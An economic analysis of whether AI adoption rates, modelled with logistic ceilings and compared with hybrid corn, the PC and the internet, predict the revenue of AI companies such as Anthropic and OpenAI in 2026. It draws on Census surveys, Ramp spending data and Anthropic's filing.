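In spring 2026 the curves are only 0.4 points apart, and chance alone can move a single Census reading by half a point. But the number of firms using AI could grow by about 40% from its September level under the low ceiling and more than triple under the high one. At this stage, a small error in a reading can greatly change the estimated ceiling. If the April reading had been 21.6%, the logistic curve through all three points would have had a ceiling of 28%.

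The April reading was 19.8%, below both curves. The Census Bureau found that the rate stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, while both curves pass 20% in March, so the April reading was not an outlier. No logistic curve with a fixed ceiling goes through all three readings. On such a curve, the percentage growth in users can only slow down, but the Census rate grew by 14% in the first half of the period and by 24% in the second. Differences between the survey's panels or a rising ceiling may account for some of that. Both curves miss the data by at least twice as much as they differ from each other.

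A longer series would help, but the Census data from before November 2025 cover a narrower kind of use, which would have its own ceiling.

Waiting would help more, because by September 2027 the curves are 4.6 points apart, far more than sampling error. The survey could then rule out at least one of them, if the Census Bureau doesn't change its question. They separate because the low curve passed its halfway point in November 2025 and is already flattening, while the high curve doesn't reach halfway until August 2028. In general, the ceiling starts to show only once growth has slowed, and by then much of the growth an investor hoped to buy has already happened.

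Adoption can pick up again after a real slowdown, so a slowdown doesn't necessarily mark a ceiling. In the second quarter of 2025, growth slowed in most of the five large industries that Allen examined, although in finance the adoption rate more than doubled over the year to September. The rate among large firms dipped that summer, but it rose by about ten percentage points between February and October 2026.

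### Where hybrid corn stopped

The classic study of adoption ceilings is Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957). In the 1930s American farmers began to replace traditional corn with hybrid corn, which seed companies produce by crossing inbred lines. Griliches fitted separate logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in each state and in smaller farming districts. This reduced the differences between places to three numbers: when adoption began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off.

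All three varied a great deal. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) dated the start of adoption in each area to the year hybrids reached 10% of the corn acreage. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. The South started later partly because breeders had to develop a suitable hybrid for each locality, and good Southern hybrids did not appear until the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the areas where they expected to earn the most.

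A near-zero rate in Georgia in 1940 therefore meant that nobody had yet made the right product. Low AI use among roofers, for example, could mean the same. In that case, their adoption curve has hardly begun, and a forecast based on office work would be of little use in predicting it.

Adoption of hybrid corn reached a higher ceiling where switching was more profitable. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more than traditional corn almost everywhere, which added more bushels on good land. The gain was 7.5 to 10 bushels an acre on land that had produced 50, but only 3 or 4 on land that had produced 20. If switching cost a farmer the equivalent of five bushels an acre, it would be profitable on the good land but lose money on the poor land.

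| Area | Share of corn acreage in hybrids |
| --- | --- |
| Most of the Corn Belt | close to 100% by 1959 |
| Deep South | still changing in 1959, heading for 70–80% |
| Western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas | levelled off at 30–60% |

In the western areas, yields were so low and unreliable that hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land. A seed seller who counted half of western Kansas's acreage as room to grow in 1959 would have been including land where hybrids lost money.

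The national total doesn't show regional differences. Hybrids went from about 0.1% of American corn acreage in 1933 to 96.3% in 1960, according to Sutch, because most of the corn grew where hybrids were profitable. The reverse could happen with AI. Most firms are small and many do manual work, so an adoption rate that counts every firm equally could level off at a modest figure even if nearly every bank and software company used AI.

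Griliches could estimate the ceilings because, by the late 1950s, most areas had reached them or come close. He could not have estimated them from the early years of the curve, and early adoption may not even have been evidence that hybrids were profitable. Sutch argues that hybrid corn had no clear economic advantage in 1936, and that early adoption owed more to a sustained campaign by the US Department of Agriculture. Henry Wallace, the department's secretary, had founded the largest hybrid seed company and kept a financial interest in it. During the droughts of 1934 and 1936, one experimental hybrid proved able to withstand dry weather, and later varieties yielded more. If Sutch is right, adoption began with promotion and became profitable later, yet the curve has the same smooth S shape that Griliches explained by profit.

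Farmers who switched to hybrid seed tended not to go back, because they no longer saved their own seed and had bought tractors and fertiliser tanks to get the most out of the hybrids. A firm can quickly cancel a chatbot subscription, so early AI adoption is less of a commitment.

### How AI compares with the PC and the internet

The best-known comparison with earlier technologies is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which lines up adoption of generative AI, the personal computer and the internet by years since each one's first mass-market product. It uses the Real-Time Population Survey, whose AI questions copy the wording of 1980s government survey questions about computers, so the answers are unusually comparable.

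| Technology and starting date | Early adoption | Later adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal computer, August 1981 | 20% after 3 years | 70% after 22 years |
| Internet, April 1995 | 20% after 2 years | 60% after 7 years, then about 90% over the next two decades |
| Generative AI, November 2022 | 39.6% after 2 years | not yet known |

Generative AI spread faster at first than either. Most of its lead over the PC came from use outside work, where 34% of people used it after two years, compared with 5% who used a computer at home after three. At work, 27% used generative AI and 25% used a PC. Bick and colleagues point out that a PC was expensive, whereas a chatbot is free or cheap and needs no technical skill. People will try a free product for a much smaller benefit, so similar adoption at work does not imply similar benefits.

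The results depend partly on the start date chosen for each technology. The PC's start date is 1981, when IBM released the first computer to sell more than a million units. But the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 all went on sale in 1977. If the count began then, computers would have taken seven years instead of three to reach 25% of workers, and generative AI would look much faster by comparison. The internet's start date is when the National Science Foundation shut down its own network and opened the way for commercial traffic, although people were online before that. According to a footnote, the researchers chose the dates partly on the basis of answers from ChatGPT.

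The St. Louis Fed's research summary, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, applies the million-unit test to AI as well. It starts counting from ChatGPT because that was the first generative AI model that would "eventually" sell a million subscriptions. The test is reasonable, but it picks the starting product by its later success, so it leaves out any slow years before the first successful product for all three technologies.

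The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised its estimate of overall use in late 2024 from about 40% to 45%. It also concluded that AI had spread faster than the PC at work as well as overall, whereas the earlier version had found the same pace at work.

None of this helps much in predicting where adoption will stop. The PC and the internet both reached 20% within three years of their starting dates. The internet then gained 40 points in five years, while the PC took 19 years to gain 50. An investor could not have predicted from the early figures, even at 20%, how fast the rest of the growth would come. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs was about the same in the third quarter of 2026 as in November 2025, after rising and falling in between. That may be temporary, but a fast start does not rule out an early plateau.

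### The technologies missing from the charts

People looking for precedents naturally think of technologies they know, and they know them because those technologies succeeded. This leads to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted.

Suppose 20 technologies each reached 10% of firms. Eight went on to pass 80%, and the other 12 levelled off between 12% and 40%. A chart of famous technologies would show only the eight. An investor looking at it would conclude that a product at 10% is almost certain to pass 80%, when only two in five of the technologies did.

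UBS's smartphone comparison is a good example of what can happen after adoption reaches 10%, but UBS chose smartphones knowing how they had turned out. The Economic Innovation Group uses the example of industrial robots, which had reached only 12% of American manufacturing establishments after sixty years. Robots were not a failure, and since they are probably most common in big factories, they must affect far more than 12% of manufacturing workers. But a robot maker that had counted every other establishment as a future customer would have overestimated its market for decades.

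The same bias can occur within a single technology. Economists usually describe hybrid corn as a rapid and complete success, which it was in Iowa. Someone who used Iowa to predict adoption in western Kansas would have overestimated its growth by at least 40 percentage points.

A fairer test would list every technology that reached 10% of a comparable population in some period, whatever happened to it next, and calculate what share passed 50%. The failures would be hard to find, because statistical agencies rarely keep measuring a product that has stopped spreading. Even a good list would give only a rough starting probability for AI. An investor would then have to adjust that probability for how AI differs from the other technologies, most importantly in that it is still changing quickly.

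### What if the ceiling itself is rising?

Optimists reasonably object that a fixed ceiling assumes a fixed product, whereas AI models keep improving and the price of using them keeps falling. A firm that has no use for today's chatbot may have a use for next year's assistant. In that case K is not a constant, and we can infer little about AI from the levels at which adoption of older, more static products stopped.

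Griliches would have agreed with much of this. His 1960 article says the ceiling for hybrid corn was "not unique or constant" and would change with better hybrids and better markets for corn. In *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* (1998), he was unhappy with having made adoption depend on time. An appendix to his thesis had tried a different model, in which rising quality and a falling price drive adoption. Quality did keep rising, according to field trials reported by Sutch of varieties introduced between 1934 and 1989. Yields improved by an average of 1.16 bushels an acre for each later year of introduction.

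Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, tested the idea by comparing two models of how short-stemmed wheat varieties spread in the United States. One had a fixed ceiling, while the other let the ceiling move and allowed for changes in the technology and for farmers dropping it. The second model fitted the data better. That supports the optimists' point, but a more flexible model will usually fit past data better, and forecasting with it requires predicting how the technology will change.

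How far the ceiling on adoption can move depends on why non-users stay away. Suppose a tool costs $30 a month. Of 100 firms, 35 value it at more than $30, 15 at between $15 and $30, 14 at some amount below $15, and 36 at nothing. The ceiling is 35%. Halving the price would raise it to 50%, and so would doubling the tool's value to every firm at the old price. Neither change would win over the last 36 firms, which would need a product that does something new. Firms without AI mostly say that it doesn't apply to them, so new kinds of product probably matter more for the ceiling than lower prices do.

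A rising ceiling is hard to detect from the adoption rate. If adoption starts at 24.6% in September 2026 with an r of 1.0, and the ceiling rises from 35% to 45% over two years, adoption reaches about 38% in September 2028. A curve drawn through the two Census readings with a fixed ceiling of 45% also reaches about 38% by then, and the two curves stay less than a percentage point apart throughout. An analyst who saw only the national rate could not tell whether AI had become useful to more firms or had only spread among firms that would have benefited all along.

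What late adopters buy could show whether the ceiling on adoption has moved. Some buy a tool that has existed for years, perhaps because a competitor finally showed it to them, and these firms were always below the ceiling. Others buy something that did not exist a year earlier, which is a sign that the ceiling has moved. The Census Bureau could ask new users which product they adopted and whether they had previously considered AI irrelevant. It could also repeat its question about reasons for non-use with the same wording to see whether fewer firms think AI does not apply to them.

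Renewed growth after a long plateau would be another sign, especially if it followed a clear improvement in the products. Ramp's index stalled in late 2025 and then climbed again, which fits this pattern, but the stall lasted only a few months and Ramp's customer base was changing at the same time. The faster percentage growth in the Census rate after April 2026 also fits, as long as it continues.

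Firms' expectations may give some warning that adoption is about to speed up. The Economic Innovation Group noticed that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to rise in August 2024, about six months before actual use sped up. But expectations also rise when adoption is climbing towards a fixed ceiling, so they are more useful for predicting when adoption will grow than where it will stop.

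The most convincing evidence would come from cases where a company releases an AI product in some countries or languages before others, or cuts the price for only some customers. Researchers can then check whether adoption rises more among firms that got the change than among similar firms that did not. If it does, and the new users stay, the ceiling on adoption has risen for those firms.

The ceiling on adoption can also fall. A company that has been selling below cost may raise its prices, a serious security breach may deter cautious firms, or buyers may find that a tool is worth less than they had hoped. Anyone who relies on a rising ceiling should therefore say in advance how high it will go and by when. Otherwise, they can explain away any disappointing survey by saying that the missing customers are waiting for the next model.

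## Does revenue rise and fall with the adoption rate?

AI companies' revenue depends on how many adopters pay and how much each of them spends, as well as on the adoption rate, so knowing where adoption will stop isn't enough to predict it.

Two examples with invented numbers show that adoption and revenue can grow at very different rates. In the first, adoption doubles, but new customers spend only a quarter as much as existing ones, so revenue rises by 25%. In the second, there are no new customers, but existing customers use 20 times as many tokens while the price per token falls to a thirteenth of its previous level. Each customer then spends 20/13 as much as before, so revenue rises by about 54%. A survey would show that adoption doubled in the first case and didn't change in the second, even though revenue grew more than twice as much in the second.

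### Revenue and adoption in 2026

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the most detailed public record of an AI company's revenue. The company filed it with the US securities regulator on November 2, ahead of a planned share sale. The table shows Anthropic's quarterly revenue, from Sacra's *Anthropic*, alongside the Census adoption rate near the end of each quarter. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full year's revenue minus revenue for the first nine months.

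| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Firms using AI, BTOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | nearly 18% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | 18.9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | about 21% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | 24.6% |

Over these three quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose more than eightfold, while the share of American firms using AI rose by a little over a third. If revenue had grown only as fast as adoption, it would have reached about $2.8 billion a quarter instead of $17 billion. Anthropic sells worldwide and the Census Bureau counts only American firms, but faster adoption abroad could hardly account for a sixfold difference.

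The timing of revenue growth doesn't match the adoption rate either. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), just when the Census rate was rising fastest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's Opus models and to strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and mentions claims that summer is a slow season. All of these explanations concern how much people wanted to use Claude, rather than how many firms were still without AI.

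OpenAI has filed only a confidential draft, so its figures come from executives and leaks. Many of them are run rates, which Willison (2026) describes as typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. OpenAI's run rate passed $40 billion in August, about double its level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said third-quarter revenue rose roughly 50% to about $10 billion, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026). The 50% is presumably growth on the previous quarter, because OpenAI was earning only a little over $5 billion a quarter at the end of 2025.

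The share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI barely moved, from 39.5% in May to 39.8% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Yet business customers came to supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, earlier than the company had projected. The enterprise business grew 32% in July alone, according to an internal memo seen by Bloomberg and cited in 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026). If OpenAI's customers elsewhere resembled those on Ramp, most of this growth came from businesses that were already paying.

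Some of the leaked numbers may be too high. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, a similar annualised measure, was nearing $70 billion and that enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. Blake gives a revised figure of $50 billion and attributes part of the change to different accounting. Quarterly revenue of $10 billion equals $40 billion a year, which is consistent with $50 billion for a company growing quickly, but not with $70 billion. The accounting difference may also have inflated the reported growth in enterprise sales.

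Comparing OpenAI's revenue with Anthropic's is also risky. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* raises the question of whether a company books sales through cloud providers gross or net. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue under gross accounting and $80 under net. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud providers, so the choice could change its reported revenue considerably.

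### How much of the growth came from new customers?

Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% suggests that most of its revenue growth came from existing customers. If the figure covers all of Anthropic's customers, those who provided $1.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 provided about $12.4 billion a year later. That $11.1 billion increase is roughly 71% of the total increase of $15.6 billion, and customers who joined during the year account for the other 29%.

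But companies often calculate retention only for their larger accounts, which may have grown faster than the rest. If the 900% applies only to customers who supplied three quarters of the earlier revenue, and the other existing customers spent the same as before, existing customers would account for 53% of the growth, so they supplied at least half of it under either assumption.

Some of Anthropic's new customers were already paying for AI. On Ramp, only about 40% of Anthropic's gain in adoption between January and July 2026 came from businesses that had not been. If the same share held for Anthropic's new customers everywhere, and both groups spent equally, businesses new to paying for AI accounted for between 12% and 19% of its revenue growth. This estimate is crude because the periods don't quite match and Ramp's customers are unusual. But it would have to be too low by a factor of three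 or more for these businesses to have been the main source of growth.

Anthropic's revenue also appears to have grown faster than its adoption rate between July and October. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose from about 43.5% to 44.8%, a relative increase of 3%, while Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose 23%, from $65 billion to $80 billion.

Revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, grew mainly because more people used it. Its revenue run rate more than doubled in the first six weeks of 2026, and its weekly active users also doubled, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Many of the new users may have worked at firms that already paid Anthropic, and a firm-weighted adoption rate would miss them.

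### A few thousand customers and a lot of programming

More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. Sacra reports that they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue, while some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. On average, a large customer spent about $2.2 million a year and a small one about $230. Another ten million small customers spending that average would add $2.3 billion a year. Anthropic would add $2.6 billion if its large customers spent 10% more.

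Revenue is concentrated even among the large customers. About 1,900 of them spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $1.7 billion each.

Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, lists the top five customers among the possible warning signs, whereas Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, does not consider customer concentration a major issue. The trend favours Azhar's view, since the top five's share of revenue fell from about 29% in the first half of the year to 21% in the third quarter. In 2025, two customers had supplied 12% each, as 程 (2026) reported in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*.

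Some investors guessed that those two customers were the programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If so, Anthropic depended on companies that resell Claude to programmers and also offer rival models. An adoption survey would count every firm that uses Cursor as an AI user, regardless of which model Cursor supplied. Anthropic could therefore lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue without any change in the adoption rate.

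Anthropic also earns revenue from programming beyond those two accounts. Claude Code had a run rate of more than $2.5 billion in February, about 18% of Anthropic's total, and programmers also use Claude through other tools. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54% and argues that firms have built it too deeply into their work to replace it easily, but also warns that Anthropic's revenue base would narrow if enterprise coding stopped growing or split among specialised tools.

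Employers spend much less on AI for office workers than for programmers. They pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Claude Enterprise for work other than coding, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). At $75 a month, Anthropic would need about 11 million more of these users to add $10 billion a year in revenue. Most firms without AI write little software, so if they adopt AI, their spending per user will probably be closer to that for office workers.

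A further 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue, as much as $2 billion in nine months, came from customers who broke its rules or terms of service. Fried reports that some outside experts believe much of this came from distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. If they are right, much of this revenue came from customers who were building cheaper competitors, and Anthropic would rather not have those customers.

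### Spending per employee and the "cracks" letters

Ramp's spending data show the same concentration across AI suppliers. In its June 2026 release, Ramp put monthly AI spending per employee at $11.38 for the median firm, $611 for the top 10% and $7,450 for the top 1%. At those rates, a firm in the top 1% with 100 employees would spend about $745,000 a month, as much as about 655 median firms of the same size.

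Spending per employee can include AI that a firm buys to serve its customers. A five-person start-up that sells an AI product may buy millions of tokens for this purpose, and dividing the bill by five gives a very large figure. A law firm or a hospital is unlikely ever to spend as much per employee, so the top 1% is a doubtful guide to where other firms will end up.

In June, Ramp was still optimistic about these firms. Spending per employee among the top 1% had risen 14.1% in a month, and Ramp judged that total spending was growing faster than firms' willingness to switch to cheaper products. By August its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, was more worried. His letter that month, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, argued that model companies were under threat because businesses were turning to cheaper models and few were adopting Fable 5, Anthropic's expensive new model. Model companies depend on businesses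 spending ever more on the most advanced models, so they could lose revenue even if no customer left.

Figures in the September letter support this. Spending per employee among the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. That $771 cut is 68 times the median firm's total AI spending per employee. Yet AI adoption on Ramp was still growing, though more slowly.

The fall may turn out smaller than it looked. Ramp raised its July figure from about $7,400 to nearly $8,000 when more transactions came in. If August's figure rises by the same proportion, the fall will shrink to less than 3%. Kharazian also notes that many engineers take holidays in August, and that AI spending dips around November and December too. A single month of data from a small group of firms is weak evidence of a lasting decline.

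The shift to cheaper models is better supported. The most advanced models, such as Opus, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, accounted for 45% of tokens at the time of the letter, down from a peak of 53% in August but still above their share at the start of July. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made a cheaper model the company-wide default because it performed well enough. Most of them were buying cheaper products from OpenAI and Anthropic rather than switching to open-source models, which at most 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used. The two companies therefore kept these customers but could earn less from each of them.

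### When does cheaper AI bring in more money?

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Customers' bills need not fall as fast, because few customers stay with last year's model. Azhar reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A firm that always buys the newest model gets better results each year and may pay about the same price per token as before.

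Ramp's measure is closer to what businesses pay. The average price they paid for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. At that pace, it would fall to about a third of its starting level in a year. Even this average reflects shifts to cheaper models as well as price cuts. A firm that buys half its tokens from a model priced at $1.60 per million and half from one priced at $0.40 pays an average of $1.00. If it starts buying three quarters of its tokens from the cheaper model, its average falls to $0.70, although neither price has changed.

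The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price, ignoring the minus sign. A price cut raises total spending when elasticity is above 1 and lowers it when elasticity is below 1, because the extra sales don't make up for the lower price. If elasticity stays constant at E, dividing the price by k multiplies the quantity by k^E and total spending by k^(E − 1). The table applies this to a 13-fold fall in price.

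| Elasticity | Increase in use | Change in total spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.6-fold | −72% |
| 1 | 13-fold | none |
| 1.17 | 20-fold | +54% |
| 1.5 | 47-fold | +261% |

The third row is the example from the start of this section. A modest difference in elasticity determines whether spending collapses or booms, and the adoption rate doesn't help predict which will happen.

After the 41% fall in the average price per token on Ramp, businesses had to buy 69% more tokens to keep total spending level. Volumes had been growing, but Kharazian doubted that they were growing fast enough. At Anthropic, however, heavier use outweighed the effect of lower prices. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. The $600 million probably does not include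 revenue lost when customers chose cheaper models, which is the change that worried Kharazian.

Lower spending per task may become a larger test of whether revenue follows adoption. According to Anthropic's filing, customers pay about 40% less per task with Claude Opus 5.5 than with its predecessor, Opus 5. Customers who switch would have to give it about two thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as before.

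The fact that revenue rose while prices fell does not prove that elasticity is above 1. The models also improved and new products came out, so customers might have bought more even at the old prices. Cutting prices for only some customers, chosen at random, would separate the effect of price from the effect of those other changes.

Investors can also misjudge the whole market if they generalize from one company. If OpenAI alone cuts its prices, it attracts work firms would otherwise have given to Claude, so demand for its models looks very elastic. If Anthropic then matches the cut, the work may move back and both companies earn less per token. Total spending grows only if lower prices lead firms to use AI for work they would not have given to any model before.

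### How revenue could multiply without new adopters

Optimists expect agents to supply much of that additional work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by reading a company's code, editing it, running tests and correcting its mistakes. Each step uses tokens, so an employee who delegates work to agents can use far more tokens than a colleague who only asks a chatbot questions.

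Anthropic reported one such project in September 2026, in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological datasets for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. At the Opus 5.5 list prices that Sacra gives, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the project would cost between $840 and $4,200, as much as 42 to 210 monthly subscriptions at $20. The adoption rate would be the same whether firms ran one such project a year or one every day.

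Anthropic earns more when its existing customers use its products more, because most of its revenue comes from usage-based charges. These charges supplied 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions supplied 21%. If average spending per customer doubled every year for three years, revenue would rise eightfold with no new customers.

Large companies could afford to spend much more. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, Fried reports, and this spending was less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. A tenfold increase would still take less than 1% of their expenses, but that doesn't show that they have a use for ten times as much AI. The recent growth in existing customers' spending is much better evidence that they want more.

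The technology analyst Ben Bajarin instead argued from low adoption. He responded to the filing with "We are so early" and pointed to 300 million businesses outside China, which spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. That averages about $5,000 per business, but if software spending is nearly as concentrated as AI spending, most of the 300 million spend a small fraction of that. Anthropic's results suggest that it would earn more from a few thousand of the largest businesses.

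### Why existing customers might spend less

Revenue that depends on how much customers use AI tools can fall if they use them less. Fried notes that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and have no multiyear commitment. According to Sacra, Anthropic has $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it has yet to earn, which is less than its revenue in the third quarter alone.

Some sceptics argue that investors are subsidising AI prices and that demand will shrink once companies have to charge what the service costs. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, for example, raising prices by 50% would reduce revenue by 18%. Optimists who expect lower prices to increase revenue because demand is very elastic should also expect higher prices to reduce it.

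Anthropic's accounts do not fit a strong version of this objection. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its entire spending on computing and infrastructure, which includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests. The ratio had fallen from 2.08 a quarter earlier because Anthropic rented $5 billion of expensive computing capacity at short notice. It made an operating loss of $567 million, but only after deducting a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Some plans may still lose money, especially flat-rate subscriptions with very heavy users, and other companies may subsidise more.

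Much of the spending may also come from trial budgets, which managers set aside to learn what AI can do and can easily cut afterward. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic would suffer if businesses balked at the cost of AI. Anthropic's revenue has risen considerably since then, and a ninefold increase in spending by existing customers looks more like wide use than trials. But most of that increase is less than a year old, so few customers have had to justify it in a second annual budget or during a recession.

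Competition is the most immediate danger. Michael Levine, finance chief at the technology company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space". Sacra gives examples of how quickly customers can move. Cursor built one of its programming models on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. Both companies still use AI as much as ever, so no adoption survey would show Anthropic's loss.

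Azhar's finding that new models supply most of Anthropic's revenue supports both camps. Customers clearly pay for improvements, which is good for a company that keeps making them. But Anthropic also has to win much of its revenue again every six months, and one disappointing model could lose it a lot of that revenue.

### What the forecasts need from users

JPMorgan Chase estimates that AI would have to bring in about $650 billion a year. Many combinations of user numbers and spending could produce that revenue. The table divides the $650 billion by several levels of spending that customers have already reached.

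| Level of spending | Per year | Number needed for $650 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee at Ramp's median firm | $137 | 4.8 billion employees |
| Subscriber at $20 a month | $240 | 2.7 billion subscribers |
| Non-coding user of Claude Enterprise, at most | $900 | 720 million users |
| Employee at a firm in Ramp's top 10% | $7,300 | 89 million employees |
| Employee at a firm in Ramp's top 1% | $86,000 | 7.5 million employees |
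| Anthropic customer above $100,000 | $2.2 million | 296,000 customers |

To reach the forecast revenue at the median firm's spending per employee, the industry's customers would need more employees than there are workers in the world. At the spending level of the top 10% of firms, they would need 89 million, which is a lot but conceivable. A forecast of this size therefore depends on many ordinary customers coming to spend like today's heavy users, which might not happen even if adoption reached 100%.

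OpenAI projected 220 million paying subscribers for 2030. If each paid $20 a month, they would bring in about $53 billion a year, or 8% of the annual revenue JPMorgan Chase said the industry needs. The rest would have to come from businesses, advertisers, more expensive plans and OpenAI's competitors.

Forecasts for Anthropic mostly extrapolate from its revenue rather than from adoption rates. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst notes that the July run rate of $65 billion was already a third of the company's projection for 2028, which implies a projection of about $195 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates what a buyer would earn at a reported price of $2 trillion. Next year's revenue would be about $82 billion if the third-quarter slowdown continues, or about $193 billion if Anthropic grows at the slowest of eight rates measured from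 its filing. If later growth matches Alphabet's best ten years, the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year in the first case, less than on a government bond, and 11.4% to 13.9% in the second.

Anthropic's costs are more certain than its revenue. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027, roughly equal to a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Another $378 billion is due between then and the end of 2030. That is about $116 billion a year, or 1.7 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, before staff pay. Anthropic could cover the extra $48 billion a year if its present customers spent about 70% more, or if it added 22,000 large customers or 210 million small ones at today's average spending per customer.
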